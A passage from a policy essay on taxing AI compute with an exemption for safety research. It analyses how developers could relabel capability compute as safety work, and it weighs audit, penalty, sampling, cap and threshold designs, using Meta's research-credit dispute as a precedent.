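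Meta says the facilities require real experimentation, but it declined to tell the Times what made them experimental. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said it had invested $200 billion in R&D over five years and, like other companies of its size, had used "the tax incentives Congress established decades ago".

Tax specialists disagree about Meta's plan. EY, which audits Meta, approved it and has since pitched the approach to other companies, but some people in Meta's own finance department doubted that the IRS would accept it. ITEP's *Meta’s Outlandish Tax Breaks for AI Data Centers* argues that Congress meant the credit for research into unanswered questions, not for whatever equipment a technology company needs. Lisa De Simone, a former EY tax adviser, pointed out that Meta warns investors that the IRS might overturn billions of dollars of its tax benefits.

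That warning is weaker evidence than it sounds. Meta's reserve for tax positions the IRS could challenge rose from $12.9 billion to $18.74 billion in two years, and research credits are the first item Meta mentions. But the reserve also covers a separate dispute about how Meta prices deals with its foreign subsidiaries, and accounting rules require companies to set money aside for uncertain claims, including ones they expect to win. Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft each report more than $1 billion a year in research credits and haven't flagged them as a risk.

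The IRS may take years to settle whether spending was labelled correctly. Meta is still disputing with the IRS whether more than $4 billion of Mark Zuckerberg's pay counts as research spending, and the Tax Court did not issue an opinion in the dispute over Meta's 2010 taxes until May 2025. If a compute tax took as long to enforce, rulings would come several generations of AI models too late.

The incentive would also be stronger than the one Meta faces. Under the version of the research credit that most technology companies use, a company gets a credit for 14 percent of its qualifying spending above half of its average for the previous three years, so relabelling a dollar as research saves it at most 14 cents. An exemption from a 20 percent compute tax would save it 20 cents per dollar.

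### When half the exempt compute is false

Suppose the hypothetical developer relabels 6 million of its 94 million units of capability compute as safety research. This is only 6.4 percent of its capability compute, but it doubles the exempt total from 6 million units to 12 million. The monthly tax falls from $18.8 million to $17.6 million, so the government loses $1.2 million to relabelling, the same amount it gives up by exempting real safety research.

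Small errors matter this much because capability compute is almost 16 times as large as safety compute. If a share e of capability compute C passes as safety research, and S is the real safety compute, the false share of the exempt account is:

eC/(S + eC)

| Capability compute relabelled | False units (million) | False share of exempt compute | Monthly tax lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.9 | 14 percent | $0.2 million |
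| 2 percent | 1.9 | 24 percent | $0.4 million |
| 6.4 percent | 6.0 | 50 percent | $1.2 million |
| 10 percent | 9.4 | 61 percent | $1.9 million |

The second row matches the Chinese estimate. For a quarter of its reported safety research to be relabelled capability work, a company would need to relabel only about 2 percent of its capability work, which it could do with a few generous classifications.

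The lost revenue is a modest share of an $18.8 million bill, and even in the last row the tax still falls on 90 percent of capability compute. So if the tax is meant to slow capability research, it can still work with the exemption despite a good deal of cheating. Cheating does more harm if the government also relies on the reported figures, for example to judge whether the industry takes safety seriously. In the third row, the government would believe that the developer had doubled its safety research when nothing had changed.

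Relabelling does far more harm to a safety floor. A developer with 6 million units of real safety research could meet a 25 percent floor by relabelling another 19 million units, a fifth of its capability work, and the rule would then achieve nothing. The incentive is also larger, since at a charge of $0.50 for each missing unit, relabelling would save the company $9.5 million a month.

### Six percent of what

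In the AI Futures Project's proposal for audited compute accounts, Larsen and Dean consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra audit measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. Their summary doesn't specify what the 6 percent is a percentage of. Total compute is the most likely base, because their disclosures divide up all of a company's compute, but the choice of base makes an enormous difference to a safety exemption.

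The table applies each possible tax base to the hypothetical developer. When the base is total compute, it adds 100 million units a month for customers. It assumes that every error favours the company, as it would if the company were cheating.

| What the 6 percent is a share of | False units (million) | False share of exempt compute | Monthly tax lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reported as safety research | 0.4 | 6 percent | $0.1 million |
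| Capability compute | 5.6 | 48 percent | $1.1 million |
| All research compute | 6.0 | 50 percent | $1.2 million |
| All compute, including customers | 12.0 | 67 percent | $2.4 million |

On the most likely reading, an audit that met the target could still leave two-thirds of the exempt compute falsely labelled. The same audit would work quite well for Larsen and Dean's original purpose. If capability research were capped at 15 percent of a company's compute and the company hid another 6 percent, the true figure would be 21 percent, less than a third of the 66 percent in their example without a cap. A six-point error is tolerable for a quantity of 66 percent but far too large for one of 3 percent.

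Larsen and Dean worry most about companies classifying capability work as something else or moving it to compute outside their own accounts. Neither requires a deliberate lie. If managers want a low capability figure, staff can produce one by resolving each doubtful case in the company's favour.

Lifland notes that a company could use another company's publicly available models for its own AI research. The chip-hours would then appear in the other company's accounts as service to customers, so a tax on research compute alone would not cover them. A tax on all compute would cover them if the other company owed it too, but not if the chips were in a country without the tax.

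### Raising the cost of a false label

Larsen and Dean want every disclosure, which would carry penalties for false statements, to state explicitly that the company used neither loophole. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, because the chief executive and the board would want to be sure the statement was true. They concede that it wouldn't stop executives who are willing to lie, or employees who hide what they are doing from the leadership.

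How large the penalty must be depends on the chance of detection. Let D be the chance that officials detect a false claim, and F the penalty as a multiple of the unpaid tax. A company that relabels risks paying the tax plus the penalty, so cheating stops being profitable on average when:

D × (1 + F) ≥ 1

US tax law normally adds a penalty of 20 percent of the unpaid tax for a careless or substantial underpayment and 75 percent for a fraudulent one. With a 75 percent penalty, officials would have to catch about 57 percent of false claims to make cheating unprofitable on average. If they caught a quarter, the penalty would have to be three times the unpaid tax. Penalties that large would deter honest companies from claiming the exemption for borderline research, so a sensible law would reserve them for concealment and false records. A company that disclosed the facts but whose label an auditor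 rejected would owe only the tax and interest.

Even heavy penalties would do little in a case like Meta's, where a company openly adopts a generous reading of a vague term with its accountants' approval. Clearer definitions and advance rulings would help. A company could ask the agency whether a type of experiment qualifies before it spends the money, and the agency could publish the answer so that every developer got the same treatment.

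Random sampling makes detection much more likely. If half of the developer's exempt compute were falsely labelled, the chance that all 30 projects in one of Larsen and Dean's random samples were genuine would be about one in a billion. But a false project can be hard to recognise from its description. If auditors spotted only one in ten, they would still miss all the false projects in the sample about a fifth of the time. Sampling therefore works best when auditors can inspect the code and question the researchers for each sampled project.

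A cap on the exempt share limits how much tax companies can avoid by relabelling, and it doesn't require the government to judge individual projects. If the law exempted no more than 10 percent of a developer's research compute, this developer could relabel at most 4 million units and save $0.8 million a month. But a company that really did 20 million units of safety research would pay the tax on half of them, and its next safety experiment would cost as much as under a uniform tax. Developers that devote the largest share of their compute to safety research would lose the most. A government could reduce that loss by raising the cap for companies with several clean audits.

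Another design is a threshold like China's. In the Chinese study's simulations, it is more cost-effective than an ordinary tax credit when relabelling is common. One likely reason is that a company gains nothing from false labels beyond the threshold, whereas a credit pays for every one. For compute, the government might cut the tax rate from 20 to 15 percent for any developer whose safety share reached 10 percent. The hypothetical developer would save $5 million a month by adding 4 million units to its safety account. That saving of $1.25 a unit would be an equally strong reason to do the research or to fake it, so auditors would have to check companies just above the threshold most closely.

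Auditors based inside the company could do most of this better than visiting auditors. US banking regulators already keep examiners permanently at the largest banks. An auditor who sits near a safety team, reads the job logs as they arrive and can ask why an experiment needs a thousand chips would learn things that aren't in an annual return. Auditors would need a legal right of access, so that a company couldn't redact evidence as Anthropic did in METR's review. They would also need records from chip sellers and cloud providers, because they couldn't see compute that the company rents elsewhere and leaves out of its accounts.

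It also matters who pays the auditors, because an auditor that sells tax advice will always have some reason to accept a clever label. EY approved Meta's treatment of its data centres and then marketed the idea. The government could hire the examiners itself and charge the developers a fee. A company with Anthropic's compute bill of nearly $10 billion a quarter, and 73 percent of it going to research, would save about $350 million a year in tax by relabelling 6 percent of its research compute. Fifty examiners at $400,000 each would cost $20 million.
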